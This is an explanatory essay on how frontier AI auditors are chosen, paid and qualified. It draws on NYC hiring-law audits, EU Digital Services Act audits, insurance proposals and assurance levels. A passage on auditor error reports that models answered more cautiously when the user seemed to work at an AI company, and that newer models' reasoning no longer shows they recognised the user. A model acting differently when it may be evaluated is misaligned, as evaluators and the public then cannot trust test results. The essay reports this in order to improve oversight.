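In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 116 audits, published in 44 reports by 11 auditors. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so auditors did publish some unfavorable results. But 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and some auditors used invented data. One generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so its results don't show how the real tool treats applicants. Another declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked the race or sex of most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

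The city rarely checked. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement, described in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the responsible department.

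Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of the 17 concerned the auditors' independence and the quality of their work. Their firm, DCI, sells these audits, so it may gain from stricter enforcement. They report that the city saw no evidence of widespread violations and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. The city accepted most of the recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

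So p was close to zero for an auditor in New York. The legal part of L was also small, because the law places its duties on employers and not on the auditors they hire. This doesn't prove that fees biased anyone's judgement, and a law this loose might have produced poor audits no matter who paid for them.

### The yearly audits of large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor assesses whether the company complies with the act, and the company must publish the report. The act forbids fees that depend on the result and, as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes, limits the other services that an auditor may sell to the company. The company can still choose its auditor.

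Large accountancy firms did most of the first round of audits, published at the end of 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. Many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press's *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments*. X hired FTI Consulting, a smaller firm.

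The auditors did criticise their clients. In the second round, they gave negative overall opinions on 19 of the 23 services, according to the *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) by KPMG, which also conducts these audits. Their opinions on individual obligations were much more favourable.

| Opinions on individual obligations | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
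| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These numbers mean little without knowing what the auditors tested. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first reports and found that EY had often used the text of the law as its standard, together with the platform's own definition of any vague term. EY's contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, ruled out legal interpretation by the auditor. For example, the law required Facebook to handle complaints in a "timely" way, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours. An auditor who accepts such definitions checks whether the company follows its own rules, which may be weaker than the law. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that auditors had passed all eight platforms it examined on labelling influencers' advertising, although they interpreted the obligation differently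 and tested it with different rigour.

The auditors also declined to judge some of the most important matters. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all included statements like the one in EY's YouTube report, where EY gives no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". For Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, because the European Commission was investigating the company and might have evidence that EY lacked. This caution could be sincere, since an auditor should not sign a conclusion it cannot support. But Holznagel finds nothing in the act that allows auditors to skip a provision because it is under investigation, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully.

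The inequality at the start of this section covers only two choices for Lind, reporting the problem or hiding it. She could also issue a disclaimer, which means declining to give an opinion. When a regulator is already investigating, p is high, so a false clean opinion is dangerous, but a negative opinion may still lose her the client. A disclaimer avoids both risks. Nobody has shown that EY reasoned this way, but stricter checking could push auditors towards disclaimers as well as honesty unless someone also penalises unjustified disclaimers.

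FTI's audit of X shows that a paid auditor can do more. FTI examined X's handling of systemic risks, such as the spread of disinformation, even though the Commission was investigating it, and wrote that it had seen no evidence of robust and effective risk assessments. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X was the only company to get any negative opinion on the systemic risk obligations in the first round. X may have complied less than the others. In the second round, X got no negative opinions on individual obligations, and KPMG attributes the negative overall opinion to the Commission's investigations. The numbers alone don't show whether X had improved or had an easier audit.

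### Whether reputation keeps inspectors honest

Defenders of the client-pays model reply that an auditor's business depends on its reputation. If the hospital knew that Lind's firm approved everything, her signature would not persuade the hospital to buy Heron, and Tarn would have no reason to pay for the signature. In the inequality, a good reputation makes L large because one scandal could drive away every other client. Supporters of licensed verification organisations add that competition between verifiers will raise standards.

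This works when the client needs to convince someone who can tell a good auditor from a bad one. If the hospital refuses to buy Heron without a report from a firm it trusts, Tarn has a reason to pay for a strict audit. The hospital must also eventually find out which firms' past reports were wrong, and the auditor must expect to stay in business long enough for its reputation to matter.

Reputation fails to keep auditors strict when the client needs only a signature. Factories in Gujarat had to submit an audit, and any certified auditor would do, so a reputation for leniency could attract business. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even there, but about 29% of readings under the old system were still false. The same could happen with AI if a law treated all licensed verifiers' certificates as equal. Tarn would then have little reason to pay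 extra for the strictest verifier, and more competition would make a strict one easier to replace.

Having only a few large audit firms can help, since clients have fewer alternatives and each firm has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this, but say recent American history suggests it is not enough without a regulator. Enron's auditor, for example, was one of the largest in the world. The DSA audits suggest another weakness. EY, KPMG and Deloitte used similar disclaimers about algorithms, so a platform could hire any of them without readers suspecting that it had picked the least demanding firm.

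### What carries over to AI

A frontier developer's auditor will probably have few clients. If Lind's firm audited 200 similar companies, losing Tarn would cost it half a percent of its profit, and a scandal could drive away the other 199. If it had only five clients, losing Tarn would cost it a fifth of its profit, and the other four might also prefer a gentler auditor. But a shortage of skilled auditors would strengthen Lind's position. If the law required an audit and only three firms could do it, Tarn could not easily leave Lind's firm. An evaluator that takes no fee faces a similar problem, because V then includes its access to the developer's models.

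The harms that matter most may also be too rare to expose a bad audit. Suppose the problem Lind hides adds a 1% chance of a serious accident over the next four years, and investigators would trace half of such accidents to her audit. If nothing else could expose her, p would be 0.5%. With V still at $4 million, honesty would pay only if L exceeded $800 million, far more than most audit firms could lose. A careless auditor could work for decades without an accident and have an excellent reputation.

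Back-checks avoid this problem because they don't depend on an accident happening. A second team could inspect the logs to see whether Tarn ran the tests it promised, or repeat a sample of the chemistry tasks on a saved copy of Heron. In one respect this is easier than checking a factory, because a saved model stays the same while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But the second team would need the same access to confidential material as the first, and Tarn would have to keep the exact version that Lind examined, along with its tools and safety filters.

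AI inspection also lacks a clear standard, and this difference is harder to deal with. Gujarat limited particulates to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so a back-check could show that a reading was wrong. But two competent teams could disagree about whether Heron gives "real help" to someone making a chemical weapon, and their disagreement would not show that either was dishonest. Lind could soften her report through many small judgements without writing anything false.

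*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine inspection regimes in industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear power. Governments tended to do more of the checking themselves where risks were severe and uncertain, claims were costly to verify and the information was sensitive. The comparison does not measure which regimes worked best. But several of these conditions apply to frontier AI, so there is reason to doubt that a system built for routine company accounts will suit it.

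Even a truthful audit would need to be backed by penalties. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution when honest readings exposed them to a regulator that could cut off their electricity. The White House accord has no such penalty.

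## Other ways to appoint and pay AI auditors

Under the client-pays model, Tarn chooses Lind's firm, pays it and can replace it. Other arrangements give some of these powers to someone else, who will also have their own interests.

| Design | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | New conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed list | The developer, from firms the state has approved | The developer | The developer, or the state by revoking the licence | Firms compete to be as lenient as the licence allows |
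| Assignment | A regulator or a lottery | Usually the developer, at a fixed fee | The regulator | The auditor wants to please the regulator |
| Common fund | The fund's administrator | Developers, through a levy | The administrator | Developers try to influence the fund |
| State payment | A public body | Taxpayers | The public body | Politicians may want a particular result |
| Philanthropy | Donors and the evaluator, if the developer agrees | Donors | Donors, or the developer by ending access | Donors have their own causes and investments |
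| Insurance | The insurer, which the developer usually chooses | The insurer, out of the premium | The insurer | The insurer cares mainly about losses it would have to pay |

### Licensed lists and assigned auditors

American legislators have mostly preferred licensing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the laws and bills. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations earn a state designation as verifiers but does not require developers to use them. Connecticut will approve up to five verifiers in a pilot, and a company they verify can use the result as evidence in civil cases. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require the largest developers to be assessed by a licensed verifier every six months.

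*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers who opt in to certification from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would make certification very valuable, so developers would have a strong incentive to choose a lenient certifier.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in AI Frontiers that licensed verifiers would repeat the failure of the credit-rating agencies, because developers could shop among them. A report by the think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers would need a public licence. It adds that bills such as Ohio's would bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Fathom, the nonprofit that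 promotes this kind of licensing, sponsored the report.

The reply is only partly convincing, because Gujarat's auditors also needed a licence and many of their readings were still false. Weil adds that a government able to police verifiers well would hardly need them. This goes too far, since re-checking a sample of audits takes far fewer experts than doing every audit, but someone still has to re-check them.

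Assignment goes further by taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. The research review in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already has a version of this power. It can order an independent expert to review a company at the company's expense. Kalkar and colleagues adapt the idea for disputes over an AI audit. A fund would choose and pay one or more verifiers with no part in the original work to review the contested finding.

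An assigned auditor may still want the regulator to appoint it again. If the regulator has publicly praised Heron's safeguards, Lind may hesitate to report that they don't work. Stein and colleagues also note that many publicly appointed auditors do consulting work that gives them a conflict of interest. A lottery would stop the regulator from favouring particular firms, but it needs enough competent ones to choose from. If only three can run the chemistry tests, and two of them sell advice to Tarn, only one firm is eligible to audit Tarn.

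### A common fund for AI assessments

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Philanthropists could also contribute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together and provide the first money.

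An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and would keep a list of approved methods, updating it as the technology changed. Assessors would need a track record of testing AI systems by attacking them, and good security of their own. They would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

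No single company would pay its own assessor under this plan. But contributions appear to be voluntary, so a company that disliked its assessments could stop paying, and a nonprofit would struggle to punish one of its main contributors for retaliation. A compulsory levy would prevent companies from withdrawing their money, and a regulator could punish retaliation. Developers would still have some influence over the eligibility rules and the approved methods, and although they compete with each other, they would all benefit from an undemanding test. Tarn could also pay its full share and still refuse to show the assessors its files, unless the law gave assessors a right to see them.

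### Taxpayers and donors

If the state pays, it can use its own staff or hire a private firm. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, particularly those that need access to a model's inner workings. They would leave most audits of a company's management and security to private firms under public supervision. They roughly estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen working on a single threat.

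Paying auditors with public money removes their incentive to please a client, but it can expose them to political pressure. A government might want a leading national company to succeed, or want to punish a company that has criticised it. It could influence the results without interfering with any particular report, by cutting the testing budget or replacing the head of the laboratory.

Philanthropy has paid for much of the existing work, but Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small to support a full system of assessment. It also leaves developers largely in control of who is appointed. Even if a donor funded Lind for ten years, Tarn could still refuse to let her in. Kalkar and colleagues point out that when a developer invites evaluators, it controls the terms whether or not it pays them.

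### Mandatory insurance, step by step

Weil, who is also a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, would put an insurer in the verifier's place. The proposal in AI Frontiers works as follows:

1. A law requires frontier developers to carry liability insurance, and the government sets the minimum amount. Developers get no legal immunity in return.
2. The insurer examines the developer before covering it. It can use its own specialists or hire an evaluation firm, which then answers to the insurer.
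3. The insurer bases the premium on what it can observe before any accident, such as training compute, safety tests and how the developer deploys its models. It charges more where the risk is unclear, so developers have a reason to make their systems easier to examine.
4. The policy lasts a year and covers the company as a whole. The insurer can insist on safety measures, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run, triggers a fresh assessment.
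5. If the developer is liable for harm, the insurer pays up to the policy's limit.
6. The government checks that insurers can pay claims and follow standard rules of conduct. Insurers must disclose their risk assessments and are liable for false ones.

Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 backed by fire insurers, who paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want strict tests. Heron could harm people who never bought it, and Tarn's customers have less reason to worry about those people.

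The insurer has a reason to want the truth from Lind, but Tarn still chooses the insurer. The proposal therefore depends on whether a careless insurer would lose enough money to regret being careless.

### The AI insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have mostly been retreating from AI risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of large insurers' requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because of an accusation alone.

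*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no replacement product from state-licensed insurers. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were still spreading and that most clients had not checked their cover.

A few companies sell AI insurance. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re offer cover through Google Cloud, though Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* describes such arrangements as exceptions. AIUC comes closest to Weil's idea because it requires customers to hold a certificate under its own standard for AI agents, with third-party tests every quarter. But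 its limit is small for a frontier developer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves.

### Objections to relying on insurers

Insurers have little data on AI losses. Losses so far range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had a history of losses. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that early nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years. Their estimate was roughly right, whereas a government report of the time estimated once in 20,000. Trout works for AIUC, which did not fund the research.

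Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose research CSIS summarises, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced security requirements inconsistently. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that AI insurers may have to base prices on crude measures such as a company's size, but argues that this would still discourage companies from expanding too fast. Such pricing would not replace an audit, because if Tarn's premium depends only on its size, skipping the chemistry tests will not raise it. An insurer could refuse to cover Tarn without the tests, but it would have to know which tests were worth requiring.

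A failure in one widely used model could also cause thousands of losses at once. Insurance normally works because most customers do not have an accident in the same year. Tarn's policy has a limit, but its insurer might also cover hundreds of companies that use Heron.

One answer is to divide the losses into layers, as the United States does for nuclear accidents. Each reactor operator carries private insurance, all operators contribute if the losses exceed that insurance, and the government provides the last layer. CSIS describes an AIUC report that outlines an AI version, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Sharing losses would also give Tarn a reason to care about its rivals' safety. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme that charges developers according to their risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*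 suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors receive regular payments for putting up money that would be paid out if a defined disaster occurred.

Even when only one company has an accident, the insurer pays no more than the policy's limit. Weil concedes that an insurer has no more at stake in the most extreme risks than a paid auditor, but argues that the same precautions reduce both large and small harms. This is plausible for measures that stop a model from escaping its test environment, but less so for chemical weapons, since an insurer worried about everyday claims has little reason to test for that risk.

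Trout would therefore require a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects the supply of cover to run out well before that, somewhere above $500 million. The government would then have to encourage developers to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) or force insurers to create a joint pool.

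Finally, insurers might compete on leniency just as auditors do. Trout expects that under a badly designed mandate, insurers would underprice their policies to win customers and wait for accidents instead of investigating much beforehand. The largest developers would use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, so Tarn would again be choosing and paying its own inspector. Trout would ban captives for this purpose and accept only insurers with strong finances.

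A single specialised insurer would not have to compete for Tarn's business, but it might have its own reason to keep standards low. Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered every frontier developer could therefore pay out less if they were all equally careless. Trout's remedy is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care.

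Insurers can also save money by fighting claims instead of preventing accidents. Trout describes cyber insurers supplying lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because the findings might prove negligence. Without Weil's disclosure rule, the insurer might similarly know what was wrong with Heron while the hospital did not.

### One audit under three arrangements

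Suppose again that Lind finds Tarn skipped the chemistry tests. Her firm charges $3 million for the audit, of which $1 million is profit, and staying silent still costs the firm $2 million on average.

*Client payment.* Silence is cheaper, because an honest report would lose the firm $4 million in future profit.

*Levy with random assignment.* Tarn spends $20 billion on AI infrastructure and pays 0.05% of it, or $10 million, into a common fund. The fund picks Lind's firm at random from five approved firms and pays its fee. Tarn cannot affect next year's draw, so reporting the problem costs the firm nothing directly. But Tarn can complain to the fund's administrator, which could lead to the firm's removal from the list. If a place on the list brings one audit a year for four years, it is worth $4 million. The firm is then better off financially if it reports honestly, unless a harsh report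 raises its chance of removal by more than 50 percentage points.

*Insurance.* Tarn buys $300 million of cover for $24 million a year, which is 8% of the limit and within the 6–10% that Trout expects insurers to charge. The insurer hires Lind. The skipped tests would have revealed a weakness that adds a 1% chance of a $2 billion accident that year. The insurer would pay at most $300 million, so the weakness costs it $3 million on average, and the insurer wants Lind to find the weakness. It tells Tarn to run the tests or pay $3 million more for cover. The tests cost $1 million, so Tarn runs them.

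If the accident were a tenth as likely and ten times as costly, the average harm to the public would still be $20 million, but the insurer's average loss would fall to $300,000. Tarn would rather pay that than spend $1 million on tests. Even with the original 1% risk, a rival insurer that never looked for the weakness could offer Tarn a lower price, and would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim caused by the weakness.

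In this example, the levy works better for rare disasters because Lind's incentives do not depend on the size of a claim. Insurance is better at making Tarn act on Lind's findings because an insurer can raise Tarn's premium and the fund cannot. The two could be combined if the fund chose the auditor and the insurer had to use the report.

### Fixed terms, rotation and bans on other services

Some remedies let the developer choose its auditor but limit its power to dismiss or reappoint that auditor. If Tarn had to keep Lind's firm for four years, it could not dismiss the firm for an unfavorable report in the first year. The firm would still have a reason to please Tarn in the fourth year, unless the law also barred Tarn from reappointing it.

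Even then, the firm might hope to sell advice to Tarn. Koivula and Tlaie note that Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts. *Outsider Oversight* suggests that an oversight board could consider banning auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. The ban would have to apply to Lind's firm for some time after the audit, because otherwise Tarn could promise the firm work for later.

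Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in the United Kingdom must. Rotation limits friendships and brings in people who may notice what their predecessors missed. But every few years a new team must learn how Tarn's systems work, which is expensive when few people have the skills. Rotation also doesn't stop Tarn from replacing one lenient firm with another. Gujarat's old system required rotation, and false readings were still common.

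## What an AI auditor must be able to do, and how that can be proved

An audit of Tarn would be worth little if nobody on the team could tell a hard chemistry test from an easy one, even if a lottery had assigned Lind's firm to the job and a common fund had paid it. The hospital group can find out who paid Lind, but it would find it much harder to tell whether she is competent, because judging her work directly takes expertise the hospital lacks.

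### The skills an audit needs

Someone has to test Heron, or repeat the tests that Tarn ran. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that repeating a test takes technical skill with AI, a grasp of statistics and knowledge of the relevant danger, such as a biologist's knowledge of pathogens. Judging whether a test is well designed is a separate task. A model that answers questions about pathogens well may know general microbiology but be of little use to someone building a weapon, and rerunning the same questions would not reveal this.

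The team must also judge Tarn's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. Suppose Tarn argues that Heron is safe to release because it gave usable help on only nine of 200 chemistry tasks and its safeguards block most such requests. The conclusion could be wrong even if both facts are true, for instance if Tarn tested the safeguards only against clumsy requests.

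Auditing security requires yet another group of people. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can protect its public product well but its stored model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) badly. A thief who took Heron's weights could run the model without any safeguards. Some firms already test security by attempting break-ins, but Lind would need to see their findings and make sure that her work and theirs together leave nothing unchecked.

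Then someone has to examine how Tarn is run, including who can stop a release and whether warnings reach that person. Documents are a poor guide to this. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He thinks that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

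Everyone on the team also has to know what their own method cannot show. If a tester fails to get dangerous help from Heron, she has learned only that her methods did not produce it, and a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

Chiodo wants the audit team to include a counterpart for every role on the development team, since otherwise some roles would go unaudited. That may be more than is necessary. Lind needs someone who can judge each claim in her report, even if that person could not have built each part of Heron.

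### People, firms and methods

Competence can fail in the person, the organisation or the method, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Lind could be an excellent engineer at a firm that has no biologist or secure computers and does not routinely check its own work. Even if the firm were excellent too, its test could measure the wrong thing.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is a plan for developing the market in AI auditing and related services. It considers professional certification or registration for individuals, process certification for procedures such as bias audits, and accreditation for firms.

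For the roadmap, the government and the Alan Turing Institute studied the skills of AI auditors. They found that governance auditors need more leadership and strategy skills, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex systems. All need to understand risks, regulation and the sector they work in. Firms mostly train their own auditors, because relevant courses are expensive or of little practical use.

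Independence cannot substitute for any of this. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who grade how independent an audit is, accept that a badly designed audit with a high grade produces only "well-attested irrelevance".

### What each level of audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tie the conclusion an auditor may draw to the time and access she had. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

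| Level | Time and cost | Access and evidence | Example of a permitted conclusion | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Outside access to several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
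| 2. Moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
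| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Records that reveal tampering; checks on hardware; unannounced inspections by several separate teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

At Level 1, Lind would probably miss the skipped chemistry tests, because she would have little means of checking Tarn's statement that it ran them. At Level 2, she could ask for a sample of the logs. If Tarn promised 40 tests and skipped four, a random sample of five would have a 43% chance of including a skipped test, and a sample of ten would have a 70% chance. She would still be assuming that the logs she received were genuine.

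In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected Level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought that if large investments began soon, Level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027.

The levels measure an auditor's access and effort more than its skill. A weak team could spend three years inside Tarn and misread most of what it saw. The paper would address this by having accredited auditors do the work from Level 2 upwards, but it also lists an accreditation programme among the things still to be created.

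### Auditing the whole system

Testing Heron on its own would miss much of what could go wrong at the hospital, where it would read patients' records, pass summaries to other software and influence tired doctors. The aviation industry learned to inspect how parts work together as well as each part separately. Even so, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after updated control software went into service without adequate review and without pilots being trained to handle its errors.

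Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, start from those crashes and ask how far AI audits examine such joins. They searched six databases in November 2024, added others from their own collection, and screened 4,259 documents. Only 58 proposed, carried out or reviewed an audit of how an AI system's parts fit together, or how the system fits with its surroundings or other AI systems.

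Of those 58, 65.5% proposed or conceptualised an audit instead of applying an existing method. Only 44.8% used the word "auditor", and most of those left out the auditor's position, qualifications and skills. The other 55.2% may still have covered who does the work, since a document can assign it to developers or doctors without calling them auditors. Coincidentally, 65.5% also described audits shared by several kinds of people, and these documents tended to leave unclear who leads the work and answers for the result.

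Some of the audits also measured a model's accuracy and reported it as the performance of the whole system. That would be a serious error in a report on Heron. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat but helps cause harm once it is connected to a chain of software tools.

The review is a limited guide to frontier audits because its search ended two years ago, a third of the documents concern healthcare, and only 29.3% deal with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. Still, anyone writing a competence standard for auditors of whole AI systems would find little to copy in this literature.

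### Why a skilled auditor can still be wrong

Some of the uncertainty is statistical. If Heron gives usable help on 4.5% of chemistry tasks, a set of 200 tasks will produce nine usable answers on average, but the number will usually fall anywhere from three to 15. If Tarn's limit were ten, the choice of tasks could decide whether Heron passed. A result of zero would be less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that helps on 1.5% of tasks would produce no usable answers on about one in 20 such sets.

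Those figures assume that Heron behaves the same way each time, which it may not. The Frontier Model Forum reports that small changes in a prompt's wording can shift results surprisingly far, as can the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Outsiders who repeat a test sometimes find scoring errors in the original. They may also get a different number without either team making a mistake, because they tested a slightly different version of the model.

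A model may also respond to signs of who is using it. In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the user's identity. Krywko reports that when the user appeared to work at an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their written reasoning longer and more critical. The differences were small on average. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. If Heron reacts to Lind in the same way, it will look a little safer in her tests than it is for everyone else, and she will not be able to tell from its reasoning.

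Chiodo's remedy is to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. They also seldom include the requests that matter most, such as one from someone trying to make a chemical weapon. Lind would probably need both methods, and could not be sure that they would be enough.

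Finally, Tarn can change what Heron does after the audit without changing the model, for example by connecting Heron to a new tool, loosening a filter or routing some requests to a cheaper model. Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of checks to the speed of change, with a deep review of management once or twice a year, a fresh review after each release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of settings. They admit that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit. If small changes were enough, Lind would be at Tarn permanently, but if only large ones counted, the hospital would be relying on a report that no longer described the system it uses.

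### How older trades test their inspectors

Accountants must pass examinations and work under supervision before they can sign an audit. An examination is easy to repeat and hard to bluff through, but it mostly shows that a candidate knew the syllabus on the day. It is weaker evidence of whether she would notice a problem outside the syllabus, and a syllabus on frontier AI would need rewriting every few months.

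Medical and chemical laboratories take proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories, knows what is in them, and compares the answers. An organiser could test AI auditors in a similar way, by preparing a model and a set of company records with 20 planted faults, such as a disabled filter, a missing test log and a hidden way round the safeguards. If Lind's team found 14, its detection rate would be 70%, although with so few faults the true rate could be between about 48% and 86%.

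The organiser would also have to count false alarms, because a team that declared everything faulty would find all 20. Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to state the auditor's false alarm rate beside its detection rate, wherever someone has measured them. Those two rates would be more useful to the hospital than a list of Lind's degrees. They would still somewhat overstate her ability, because people take more care when they know they are being tested, and the test can't include kinds of fault that nobody has thought of.

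Repeat inspection, like the back-checks in Gujarat, avoids the first of these problems if the auditor doesn't know which jobs a second team will check. But if the second team relies on the same flawed chemistry test as the auditor, it will reach the same wrong answer, and the agreement between them will look like confirmation.

### The international standard for AI certifiers

The closest thing to an international standard of competence for AI auditors is ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It applies to bodies that certify AI management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to handle AI. According to ISO (2025), it adds AI-specific rules to an older, general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

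The published edition sets requirements on ISO's usual subjects, including staff's technical competence, how they demonstrate their knowledge and experience, and how long an audit should take. The introduction to ISO's final draft says accreditation bodies can use the document to assess whether a certifier's staff meet the minimum requirements. The draft also bars certifiers from selling their clients advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk.

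A certifier that meets this standard has shown that it can examine Tarn's arrangements for testing models, but not that it can test a model itself. Tarn might earn a certificate because it has a procedure for chemistry tests, a person responsible for them and a yearly review, even if the tests were far too easy. The standard is therefore useful for auditing how Tarn is run, but it covers almost none of the most technical parts of the audit.

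### The UK roadmap and its progress

The British plan is broader but less finished. The UK government published its roadmap on 3 September 2025 with four measures:

- a consortium to prepare for an AI assurance profession, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics;
- a framework of the skills and competencies the work requires;
- a map of the information that auditors and other assessors need from the companies they assess;
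- an £11 million fund for new methods of assessing highly capable AI.

It chose to begin with people because it judged the market too immature for certified processes or general accreditation of firms. Certificates for individuals already existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. UKAS was then piloting accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems.

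The consortium began work in June 2026 for an initial year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and BCS itself, the professional body for computing, among the founding members. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described the code, the skills framework and the information map as under way. It said the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. The fund was due to take its first applications in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still planning to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

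One finished piece of the roadmap is the Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, which is meant to develop common measures so that customers can compare assessors' claims. On 30 November, Buckley (2026) wrote in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* that delivery of the roadmap was "well underway" but did not mention a finished code or framework. Buckley works for techUK, a trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, and so is partly reporting on techUK's own project.

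Once the code and framework exist, they will describe what an assessor should know and how she should behave, but they will not measure how many faults she finds. A voluntary code also cannot stop a bad auditor from working; that would require a body with disciplinary powers.

### Whether a standard must wait for the science

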